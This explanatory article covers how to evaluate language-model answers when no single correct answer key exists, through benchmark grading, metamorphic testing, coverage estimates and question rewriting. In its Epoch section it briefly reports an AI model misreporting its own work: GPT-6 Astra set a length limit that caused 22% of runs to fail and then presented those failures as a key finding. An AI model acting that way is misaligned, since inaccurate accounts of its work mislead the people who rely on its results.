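# Evaluating AI answers without a single known correct answer

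## What makes an answer correct, and when there is no answer key

Evaluating a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, means measuring how good its answers are. Most evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI. Benchmark results have influenced the direction of the whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), interest in neural networks surged after one of them beat other programs at classifying images on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012.

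A benchmark usually consists of questions with answers written in advance. This works for a question about the height of a mountain, but works badly for a forecast, a moral dilemma or a forty-page market report. People bring all of these to language models, so evaluators still need to judge the answers. The available methods come from software testing, statistics, survey research and forecasting, and each depends on an assumption about what "correct" means for the question.

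### How a benchmark with an answer key works

An ordinary benchmark has a set of questions, an answer key (the recorded answers that count as correct), a rule for comparing a model's answers with the key, and a score. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a typical benchmark from Google with 1,000 short factual questions, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born (June 24, 1896). A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

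The simplest score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. If a model attempts 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, its accuracy is 60%. Accuracy counts a wrong guess the same as an "I don't know", so Haas and colleagues also compute the share correct among attempted questions, here 600 out of 900, or 66.7%. They then report the harmonic mean of the two figures, here 63.2%.

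One question in the set is how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The key has 200, and one model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The grading rule, taken from an older OpenAI benchmark called SimpleQA, required an answer to match the key to its last significant figure. The model's answer passes if 200 is read as having one significant figure, because 180 rounds to 200, but fails if 200 is read as having three. Haas and colleagues ran the automatic grader ten times on each response and looked at the responses where its verdicts varied most. Approximate numbers like this one were a recurring cause. Their remedy was to state the accepted range. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the key is 33.7738 and any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 is accepted. For the Cannon question, a tolerance of 5% would accept 190 to 210 and fail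 the model's answer, while a tolerance of 10% would pass it.

Cannon's actual working rate is the same under all of those verdicts. That rate is the ground truth, the fact an answer is judged against, whether or not anyone knows it. The number 200 is someone's record of the rate, probably rounded. Papers often use "ground truth" to mean the answer key, which makes it easy to forget that keys contain mistakes. Haas and colleagues found wrong entries in the key to SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also dropped 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, and 44 more whose sources differed from the recorded number by more than 5%.

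This makes sense for a test of factual recall, but it means the answer key is clean partly because questions that could not have a clean key were removed.

### Four kinds of question without a usable key

The evaluator's first step is to ask why the key is missing. There are four common reasons.

Some questions have a correct answer that nobody knows yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used the forecast that Argentina would win the 2026 World Cup. No answer key could exist in 2023, but the forecast has been checkable since Spain beat Argentina 1–0 in the final on July 19, 2026. Unsolved problems in mathematics are another example. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare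 it to a Sudoku, which is painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the odds at 96% in November 2026, in a post about a related result, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Nobody has a proof, so that opinion could be recorded in a benchmark but should not serve as its answer key. Other questions will never be settled. The dataset of crowd-written questions in *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) includes one about what India would be like if Britain had never colonized it.

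Another problem arises when several answers are correct. "Name a country that hosted the 2026 World Cup" has three correct answers (Canada, Mexico and the United States), and a grader using a key that lists only Mexico would mark the other two wrong. An ambiguous question can also have several correct answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The answer is 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 100 mg for a 20 kg dog, so a good reply is to ask for the weight or explain the calculation.

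For short factual questions, a more detailed answer key can help. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a grading procedure that includes a note listing every acceptable answer, including aliases, and any ambiguity in the question or change in the facts over time. Nobody can write a note that lists every acceptable proof. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Both proofs concern the permanent, a quantity defined on an n-by-n table of numbers, and show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in n. As Aaronson explains, Anthropic's lower bound grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)), up to a constant in the exponent, and OpenAI's slightly weaker bound grows like exp((log n)^(5/4)). Both proofs are valid, so a grader who used one as the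 key and marked the other down for differing from it would be wrong.

Other questions divide people and may have no single true answer. *Knowledge of Knowledge* includes the example "What is the meaning of true happiness?" Whether a poem is any good is another. Legal decisions are harder to classify because they mix two kinds of question. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a suspect stays in jail, nobody can verify a prediction that the suspect would reoffend. That question has a true answer, but no one observes it. Whether the court *ought* to grant bail is a separate question, on which informed people differ because they weigh fairness differently. A philosopher who thinks that moral questions have true answers might class this one as an unsolved problem. The evaluator doesn't need to settle that dispute, since no forthcoming event or proof will supply the answer key either way.

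Finally, an answer may be possible to check but take too much work. Suppose a model writes a report on a country's energy market that contains 300 factual claims, and a careful reader needs ten minutes to check each one. The model can write the report quickly, but grading it takes 50 hours. Short answers can also take too much work to check when there are many of them. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that language models are so sensitive to phrasing that confidence in a product often requires tests on millions of inputs, and that hiring enough people to label them all is often not feasible.

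Whether an answer takes too much work to check depends on the tools available. On November 20, 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines, far too many to read, but it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

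Other researchers sort questions differently for other purposes. Kirichenko and colleagues wanted to know when a model should decline to give a definite answer, and their six groups include questions with false premises and questions whose answers have gone out of date. They describe the groups as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, which is also true of the four kinds here. "Why is grass purple?", another example from *Knowledge of Knowledge*, fits none of the four, but it needs no special method because a grader can easily see whether the reply corrects the mistake. Long answers usually mix the kinds. The energy report might include a price forecast and a view on whether nuclear power is worth its risks, and an evaluator would do better to sort its parts separately than to look for one verdict on the whole.

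### Why mixing the kinds gives wrong scores

Two fans can disagree about who was the best player at the 2026 World Cup without either being wrong. One might pick Kylian Mbappé, who scored ten goals, more than anyone else, and the other might pick Rodri, who played for the winning Spanish team. But if the question is who was the *official* best player, the answer key has only one entry, Rodri, because he won that award.

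Suppose 100 fans answer the original question, without "official", and 60 choose Rodri and 40 choose Mbappé. A common family of statistical methods for combining people's labels assumes that each question has one hidden true answer, which each person reports with some chance of error. Applied to these votes, such a method would probably return Rodri as the truth and conclude that about 40% of the fans were wrong. But that 40% doesn't measure error, because the question had no fact for them to get wrong. A model graded against "Rodri" would get a zero for answering "Mbappé", and also for reporting that opinion is split, which is arguably the best answer. For a question like this, it makes more sense to keep the label distribution, the proportions in which people choose each answer.

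The opposite mistake is to settle a matter of fact by vote. One example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and ω is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that ω is below 3. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues over the decades who were extremely confident that ω = 2. An answer key based on a poll of those colleagues would have listed 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. A model that gave 9/4 a year earlier would have been correct but marked wrong. Reporting the poll as a distribution of opinion would have been no better, because ω has a single correct value.

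When voters know something about a factual question, their votes are evidence about the answer, though that evidence can mislead. On a question of taste, the votes may be all there is to measure. A 60–40 split could come from a hard question about dates or an easy one about favourite players, so the evaluator can't tell the two apart from the votes alone and has to read the question and ask what would settle it.

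### The test oracle problem

Software engineers faced a version of this problem decades before language models. To test a program, they run it on some input and compare the output with the correct output. They call whatever determines whether the output is correct a test oracle. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that testers often have no practical way to get one. One reason is that people frequently write programs to compute things they do not already know.

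The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the oracle problem as one where outputs are unknown, ambiguous or prohibitively expensive to obtain. These match three of the four kinds of question fairly well. The fourth, disagreement about values, is missing, perhaps because it rarely arises with programs that sort lists or plan routes. It can't be left out when evaluating language models. Terragni observes that the people who label test data may not agree on what "correct" looks like.

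Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs without an oracle (a means of checking whether an output is correct). The tester takes an input that the program has already handled, changes it in a way that should affect the output predictably, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to tell whether the reported route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal that from y to x, so the tester can swap the endpoints and check whether the reported distance stays the same.

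A small example shows how this catches a fault that Chen and colleagues discuss. The program records the shortest distance found so far to each town and visits the nearest unvisited town next. On each visit, it should replace a recorded distance only if the route through the new town is shorter, but the faulty version replaces it every time. Suppose towns A and B are 2 km apart, A and C are 3 km apart, and B and C are 4 km apart.

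- From A to C, the program starts with 2 for B and 3 for C. It visits B, overwrites the 3 with 2 + 4, and reports 6 km.
- From C to A, it starts with 3 for A and 4 for B. It visits A at once and reports 3 km.

The tester does not need to know the true distance to see that the two reports cannot both be right. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues give a simpler example in a survey of the method. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, a tester can check a sine program by comparing its outputs for 12 and π − 12 without knowing the correct value of either.

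A mismatch proves that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. A match is weaker evidence, because a program that doubled every distance would pass the reversal test each time. It would also pass another test that Chen and colleagues suggest, which is to cut the route at a town along the way and check that the two parts add up to the whole. The relation being tested also has to hold for the problem. In a city with one-way streets, the reversal test would report faults in a correct program.

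This last condition is hard to meet for language. The relation "if you paraphrase the question, the answer should stay the same" fails when the paraphrase shifts the meaning, or when the two answers differ but are both acceptable. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models, including GPT-4, using 36 such relations. On average, 18% of the tests failed. When they examined 937 of the failures by hand, only about 62% were real faults. If those 937 are typical, the true failure rate was nearer 11% than 18%. They also found that labelled answers, where available, exposed more faults than the relations did, so the method is best seen as a substitute for a missing answer key. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues extended the idea to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, with a formal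 rule for which sets of answers can all be true together.

The table below matches each kind of question to the methods that suit it.

| Kind of question | Example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| The truth exists but is unknown | Does P equal NP? | Consistency checks (can a model's answers to related questions all be true together?); a search for counterexamples; waiting for the event or the proof; agreement between models, if their mistakes are not shared |
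| Several answers are right | Name a country that hosted the 2026 World Cup | A key with every acceptable answer; a program that checks the answer itself, such as a proof checker |
| People disagree | Who was the best player at the 2026 World Cup? | The label distribution, with a record of whose opinions it contains |
| Checking costs too much | A report with 300 factual claims | Rubrics (lists of criteria) in the hands of experts or judge models (language models that grade answers); a cheap measure that the evaluator corrects with a small, carefully checked random sample |

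## How much of a model's use checkable questions cover

Most benchmarks use checkable questions, whose answers a grader can quickly and reliably mark right or wrong. How well a benchmark score reflects the answers people get in practice depends on coverage, the share of the model's real use that resembles the benchmark's questions.

An evaluator can measure coverage by drawing a random sample of real requests and labelling each one by a written rule. Suppose two people read 400 requests to a chatbot and agree that 100 of them resemble the benchmark's questions. Coverage is then 25%, with a sampling margin of error of about 4 points. The result also depends on whether the evaluator weights requests by importance. Someone who asks ten trivia questions and one question about cancer treatment has made mostly checkable requests, but probably cares most about the answer on cancer treatment.

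Researchers have mostly studied the two sides of this comparison separately, looking either at how benchmark designers score answers or at what people ask.

### How benchmark designers score answers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each benchmark's designers scored answers.

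| Scoring method | Benchmarks using it at least partly | Benchmarks using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the answer key | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft match (partial credit for coming close to the key) | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Judge models | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Benchmark designers were about 13 times as likely to rely on exact matching alone as on judge models alone. The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the review's questions averaged 0.524, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally, and it omits everything since 2024.

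Exact matching is slightly different from checkability. A designer can score a multiple-choice question about a moral dilemma by exact match, even though informed people disagree about the answer. And a computer can check whether a model's code works by running it, without comparing it to a recorded solution.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined set of tasks. Without random sampling, a score may not hold even for other questions on the same subject. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

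### What people ask

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public study of chatbot use. It draws on one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, sampled from May 2024 to mid-2025. To protect privacy, nobody read the messages. A language model classified each one into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers grouped the categories into seven topics. They tested the classifier against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

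OpenAI has since published newer figures. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the most common type of request, and *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts information-seeking at about one message in five. The table compares the two sets of figures, with example requests based on those in the 2025 study.

| Type of request | Example | 2025 study | October 2026 figures |
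|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | A workout plan for a particular runner | 29% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon | 24% | About 20% |
| Writing | A more formal version of an email | 24% | 21% |
| Computer programming | Code for an app | 4.2% | 4.6% |

Some of the differences between the columns probably come from how use was measured. For July 2024, the 2025 study put writing at 36% of use, while the newer figures put it at 34%. Both sets also leave out a lot of use. The 2025 study covers only adults on consumer plans, so it excludes business accounts and the coding tools that companies build on the same models. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that much programming has moved to such tools. They also cite a study in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. A coding benchmark could therefore cover a tiny share of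 one product's use and a large share of another's.

The first two rows of the table roughly separate checkable questions from uncheckable ones. Chatterji and colleagues define seeking information as asking for facts that should be the same for every user, and practical guidance as asking for advice fitted to one person. But seeking information also includes shopping questions, and "Which laptop should I buy?" has no single correct answer. Tutoring, which makes up about 10% of all messages, counts as practical guidance, though a tutor's explanation of long division can contain mistakes that anyone who knows the method could check.

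A reasonable guess is that about 25% of consumer ChatGPT messages are checkable, though nobody labelled the messages in this study for checkability. Programming, mathematical calculation and data analysis make up 7.6% of messages, and adding everything under seeking information brings the total to about 32%. That total includes some messages that are not checkable and leaves out some that are.

Sorting requests by subject also doesn't show how many have checkable answers. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults volunteered to share. About one in ten is mainly about health and medicine, more than any other subject. That category includes both the usual maximum dose of a painkiller, which is easy to look up, and whether a particular patient should have back surgery, on which surgeons may disagree.

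### Matching benchmarks to jobs and to real questions

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the work people do with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by using a web browser. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. A language model matched a sample of these tasks to entries in O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was around 90%.

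Their paper uses the word "coverage" for something different, the share of categories that contain at least one benchmark task:

coverage of categories = categories with at least one task ÷ all categories

By this measure, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills, which would correspond to 13 of O*NET's 23 job families and 35 of its 41 work activities. A single task is enough to count a whole category as covered, so the measure can differ greatly from the share of use. For example, a benchmark on technical help and images would cover two of the seven ChatGPT topics, as would a benchmark on practical guidance and writing, but the first pair accounts for about 12% of messages and the second for about 53%.

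Wang and colleagues also counted the benchmark tasks in each domain and found them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the tasks are in management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. They attribute the imbalance to convenience, because designers favour work that is easy to describe and whose results are easy to verify. That seems plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern and did not measure how verifiable each domain is.

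The gaps in coverage depend on who matches the benchmarks to work activities. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 work activities and found none for the physical and managerial ones. Wang and colleagues included benchmarks set in homes and workplaces, and matched them to some physical activities.

A map based on employment also gives weight to work that nobody brings to a chatbot. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) instead matched work-related WildChat conversations to O*NET tasks. They found that use was concentrated in areas such as the arts, finance and programming, while legal services had the lowest use of any white-collar field. They add that a task's presence in the data does not show that a model can do it, since users may only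 be experimenting or correcting the model heavily.

All of these maps sort tasks by subject. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) also covers what kind of answer people wanted. It compares 6,070 real questions about climate change with 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. A language model labelled each question by topic, user intent and expected form of answer.

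The benchmark focused on atmospheric science and had very few questions on climate policy or the energy transition, which real users often asked about. About 60% of its questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing, answered in paragraphs or lists, while the benchmark's answers were more often short statements or multiple choice.

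Liu and colleagues then compared only the questions about atmospheric science, and the differences in intent and form remained. So a benchmark can match its users' subject and still test a different kind of request. Adding questions on energy policy would not fix this if they all asked for a date or a number. The study is narrow, since all the benchmark questions come from ClimaQA and half of the real ones come from members of the French public using a specialized climate chatbot. Still, it gives the most direct evidence that comparing topics alone can overstate a benchmark's coverage. Liu and colleagues also point out that designers avoid real questions because they are often open-ended and dependent on context, which makes reference answers hard to obtain in large numbers.

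### What a benchmark score implies about all use

Suppose that 25% of a model's use is checkable and that the model is right on 90% of that part. Let c be the checkable share, a the accuracy on it, and u the unknown accuracy on everything else. Then

accuracy over all use = c × a + (1 − c) × u

The checkable part contributes 0.25 × 0.90, or 22.5 percentage points, to overall accuracy. The rest contributes 0.75 × u, where u is the model's accuracy on that part. Without more information about u, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 22.5%, if the model gets everything else wrong, to 97.5%, if it gets everything else right.

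The gap between the two limits is 75 points, the share of use that the benchmark leaves out. More questions of the same kind would make the 90% more precise but would not narrow the gap. Even a perfect benchmark score would move the range to between 25% and 100%.

Low coverage also makes comparisons between models unreliable. Suppose model A scores 90% on the checkable questions and model B scores 80%. If those questions cover 25% of use, A's lead on them puts it ahead by only 2.5 points overall. B overtakes A if it scores more than 3.3 points higher on the other 75% (0.75 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5), which a leaderboard of checkable questions doesn't measure.

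The formula assumes that every answer is right or wrong. For questions people disagree on, an evaluator has to replace "right" with a standard such as "acceptable to most of the people who would use the answer", and the result then also depends on that standard.

An assumption about u narrows the range considerably. If the model is as accurate on the rest as on the checkable part, overall accuracy is 90%. If it is up to 20 points less accurate on the rest, overall accuracy is between 75% and 90%. People who quote a benchmark score as a measure of a model's overall quality usually make an assumption like this, which needs evidence.

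### Whether scores rise together

There is good evidence that models which improve on checkable tasks also improve on others. Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that models are a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, but are catching up. Todd thinks the common argument that AI is getting better only where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, confuses being worse at something with improving slowly at it.

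One of Todd's examples is Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal work. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of its tasks, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Todd also cites LMCA, which compares models' ratings of philosophical arguments with those of experts, and a steady rise in people's ratings of models' creative writing. Todd's explanation is that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to them.

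Most of these examples come from tasks that somebody found a way to score, so they may be easier to verify than unscored ones. Others don't measure quality. Todd notes that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, but that could reflect how cheap AI-generated text is to produce. Even so, the examples come from very different kinds of work, and they are strong evidence against the idea that models stop improving on tasks without answer keys.

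Statistical studies of benchmark scores support the same conclusion. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why many test scores are correlated. The main analysis covered 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting). Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single factor was enough under the rule Zhu had set beforehand. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share.

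Four of the benchmarks represent paid work, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks. They did not form a separate factor, so whatever makes a model good at academic tests seems to help with these tasks too. This is partly because newer models are better at most things, as release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. But after Zhu removed the trend over time, the main factor still accounted for about 60% of the shared variation.

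A single factor does not capture everything, though. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. With the best-fitting prediction methods, several factors predicted scores on the hidden work benchmarks slightly better than one factor did, but with another family of methods, the single factor did better.

### Whether the level is known

The correlation between two sets of scores doesn't depend on how high either set is. Suppose four models get 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on checkable questions, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on everything else. The correlation is perfect, but if checkable questions make up 25% of use, the best model's overall accuracy is only 52.5%. If the scores on everything else were 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, the correlation would still be perfect, but the best model's overall accuracy would be about 94%.

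The legal benchmark in Todd's essay shows the same thing with real models. A rise from zero to 16% in eight months is fast progress, but a lawyer who relied on the model would still find most of the tasks unfinished. Todd's argument is about the speed of progress, so it is consistent with low scores today, though it makes them a poor guide to next year's.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A model's score on a task is the share of rubric items that its work satisfied (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to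 the model.

The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% on the real work. They also scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports scores of 164 and 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

In November Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded those two and top the index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model can therefore top the index without doing work good enough for Epoch to accept.

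Tests like these are small. The October round had 11 tasks, so raising the score on one task from 0 to 100% would raise the average by 9 points. Epoch's work is also unusual, and a model can be better at one kind of work than another. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. This suggests that "everything else" is too varied for a single value of u, and that an evaluator should estimate u separately for each kind of work that matters.

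The October round also hints at why the level might differ. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a response length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone checking the calculations against an answer key could have marked every number correct and missed the mistake.

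Before putting a rubric score into the formula, an evaluator also has to decide whether work that needs fixing counts as partly right. Hong and colleagues say that a 65% score is still a failed task, because Epoch would reject or revise the work if a person had submitted it. Suppose Epoch's tasks stood in for the unmeasured 75% of use, and the two leading models of the October round got 90% on the checkable part. With partial credit, u is 65% and each model's overall score is about 71%. On a pass-or-fail basis, u is zero because Epoch would not have accepted any of the work as it stood, and both models drop to 22.5%, the bottom of the range.

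## Turning an open question into a checkable one

Evaluators can study uses of a model that benchmarks miss by rewriting open questions so that a grader can mark the answers. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two correct answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin. Adding "in which city" leaves only Chicago. The new question is easy to mark, but it no longer tests whether a model can work out what the person wanted to know. Every conversion loses something like this, and the resulting answer key may still be wrong.

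### Keeping only questions with one answer

The Obama example comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, the benchmark that Haas and colleagues later cleaned. SimpleQA's question writers had to ask "what year" instead of "when", and name a season when they asked about a television character's partner, so that the answer would not change. Another person then answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions for which the two answers matched.

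To test the benchmark, a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Fifteen of those were grading errors and 13 were the person's own mistakes, but the other 28 were due to faults in the benchmark, an error rate of about 3%. The filter designed to remove questions with several correct answers had missed some. One asked in which year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, and both 2014 and 2015 are correct.

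The filter also discards every question that needs a long, personal or disputed answer. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gets short facts right also writes accurate long answers. The cleaned version is still used to test factual recall, for example in *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models.

Newer benchmarks apply the same filter to harder work. In *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes a data-analysis task whose answer a program can match exactly. A model attempts the task three times, and a judge model decides whether the data support a unique answer. The agent revises the task, for up to ten rounds, until the answer is unique and all three attempts fail. One task is to count how many of 45 genetic markers have become unstable in a tumour, using DNA sequences from the tumour and from healthy tissue. A scientist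 would also want to know which markers they are, but two analyses that picked different sets of the same size would get the same score.

Selecting questions that models fail can also raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer to such a question is marked as a failure. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong keys. Models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so the designer discards those and keeps 190. Models rarely match a wrong key, so assume all 50 faulty questions stay in. The finished benchmark has 240 questions, and the share with wrong keys has risen from 5% to 21%.

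The uniqueness check in AutoSciBench should catch some of these, though its results were uneven. Two judge models rated tasks from 1 to 5 on whether they had an unambiguous, reproducible answer. In materials science, the generated tasks averaged 3.49 or 3.93, depending on which model wrote them, compared with 4.76 for the human-made benchmark. In computational biology, the generated tasks scored higher than the human-made ones.

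### Multiple choice and lists of accepted answers

Multiple choice gives a question a single correct answer by limiting the replies the model can choose from. This makes marking trivial, but the model only has to recognize the right answer, and a blind guess among four options succeeds 25% of the time. The options can also exclude the best reply. If the earlier question about a dog's prednisone offered only four doses as options, the model could not ask how much the dog weighs.

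A list of accepted answers lets the model reply in its own words, but matching those words to the list is then the hard part. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) uses the example of a question about which directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. A program that looks for names would miss "Il Maestro", a nickname for Federico Fellini, and could mistake "Bergman Jr." for Ingmar Bergman. It would also give credit for Jean-Luc Godard if the response mentioned him only as someone else's inspiration.

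Judge models handle nicknames better, but what counts as a match still depends on the question. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a grader should normally accept any equivalent formula, but not when the task is to simplify one. Its test for such graders leaves out proofs, open-ended problems and numbers without a clear tolerance, because these need specialist tools or expertise.

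Matching rules can change a score. When Haas and colleagues added accepted ranges for the numerical answers in their question set, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

### Scoring a set of answers

When a question asks for every right answer, a grader can compare the model's whole set with the key:

- precision = right answers given ÷ all answers given
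- recall = right answers given ÷ all answers in the key

Suppose the question is which countries hosted the 2026 World Cup, and a model replies "Mexico, the United States, Brazil and Cuba". Two of its four answers are right, so precision is 50%. It found two of the three hosts, so recall is 67%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 57%. Naming every country in the world would give perfect recall but very low precision, and naming only Mexico would give perfect precision but 33% recall.

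Both measures need a complete key. If a correct answer is missing from the key, a model that gives it loses precision, as if it had made a mistake. Complete keys are hard to write when questions have many correct answers. Questions in QAMPARI, a dataset that Ardestani and colleagues use, have 13 on average. Recall is also the wrong measure when the request is to *name one* host, since a single country answers it fully.

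### Rewriting one question as several

An evaluator can also split an ambiguous question into clear ones. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid crowd workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When workers found more than one, they wrote a slightly edited version of the question for each answer. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" became one question about the premiere at a London cinema (November 4, 2001) and another about the general release (November 16). *ASQA* (2022), which builds on this dataset, reports 7,207 questions that at least one worker found ambiguous, each with 2 to 46 readings.

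Much of this ambiguity appears only after some research. For example, the second season of the series *Seven Deadly Sins* has 25 or 26 episodes, depending on whether a bonus episode counts. When Min and colleagues compared the answer sets that different workers gave for the same question, the average F1 was only 60.8%. Other workers then reviewed the sets. On a sample of 50 reviewed questions, F1 between the workers and the researchers was 89%. The review helped, but two people who agree on a set can both have missed an answer.

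Models have to give a rewritten question with each answer. An answer that is in the key earns credit between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its rewritten question resembles the one in the key. Precision is the total credit divided by the number of answers the model gave, and recall is the same total divided by the number of answers in the key. One version of the score compares only the edits to the original question. If the original is "Who made the play the crucible?" and the key changes "made" to "wrote", a model that adds "in 2012" instead gets no credit, although the two rewritten questions share most of their words.

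In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) say a good rewrite must have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. Rewrites that lead to the same answer count as one. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Asking who voiced Mowgli in 1967 would be clear but would change the question.

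Testing a model only on the clear versions shows whether it knows each answer, but not whether it would have noticed the ambiguity. Asking the original question doesn't fully show that either. As Tang and colleagues point out, a model may know only one of the films, so a reply of "Scarlett Johansson" could come from missing knowledge or from a failure to ask which film the user meant.

### Running tests on the output

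An evaluator can grade code by running tests on it instead of comparing it with an answer key. This works when the tests check everything the task requires and nothing else, which is hard to achieve.

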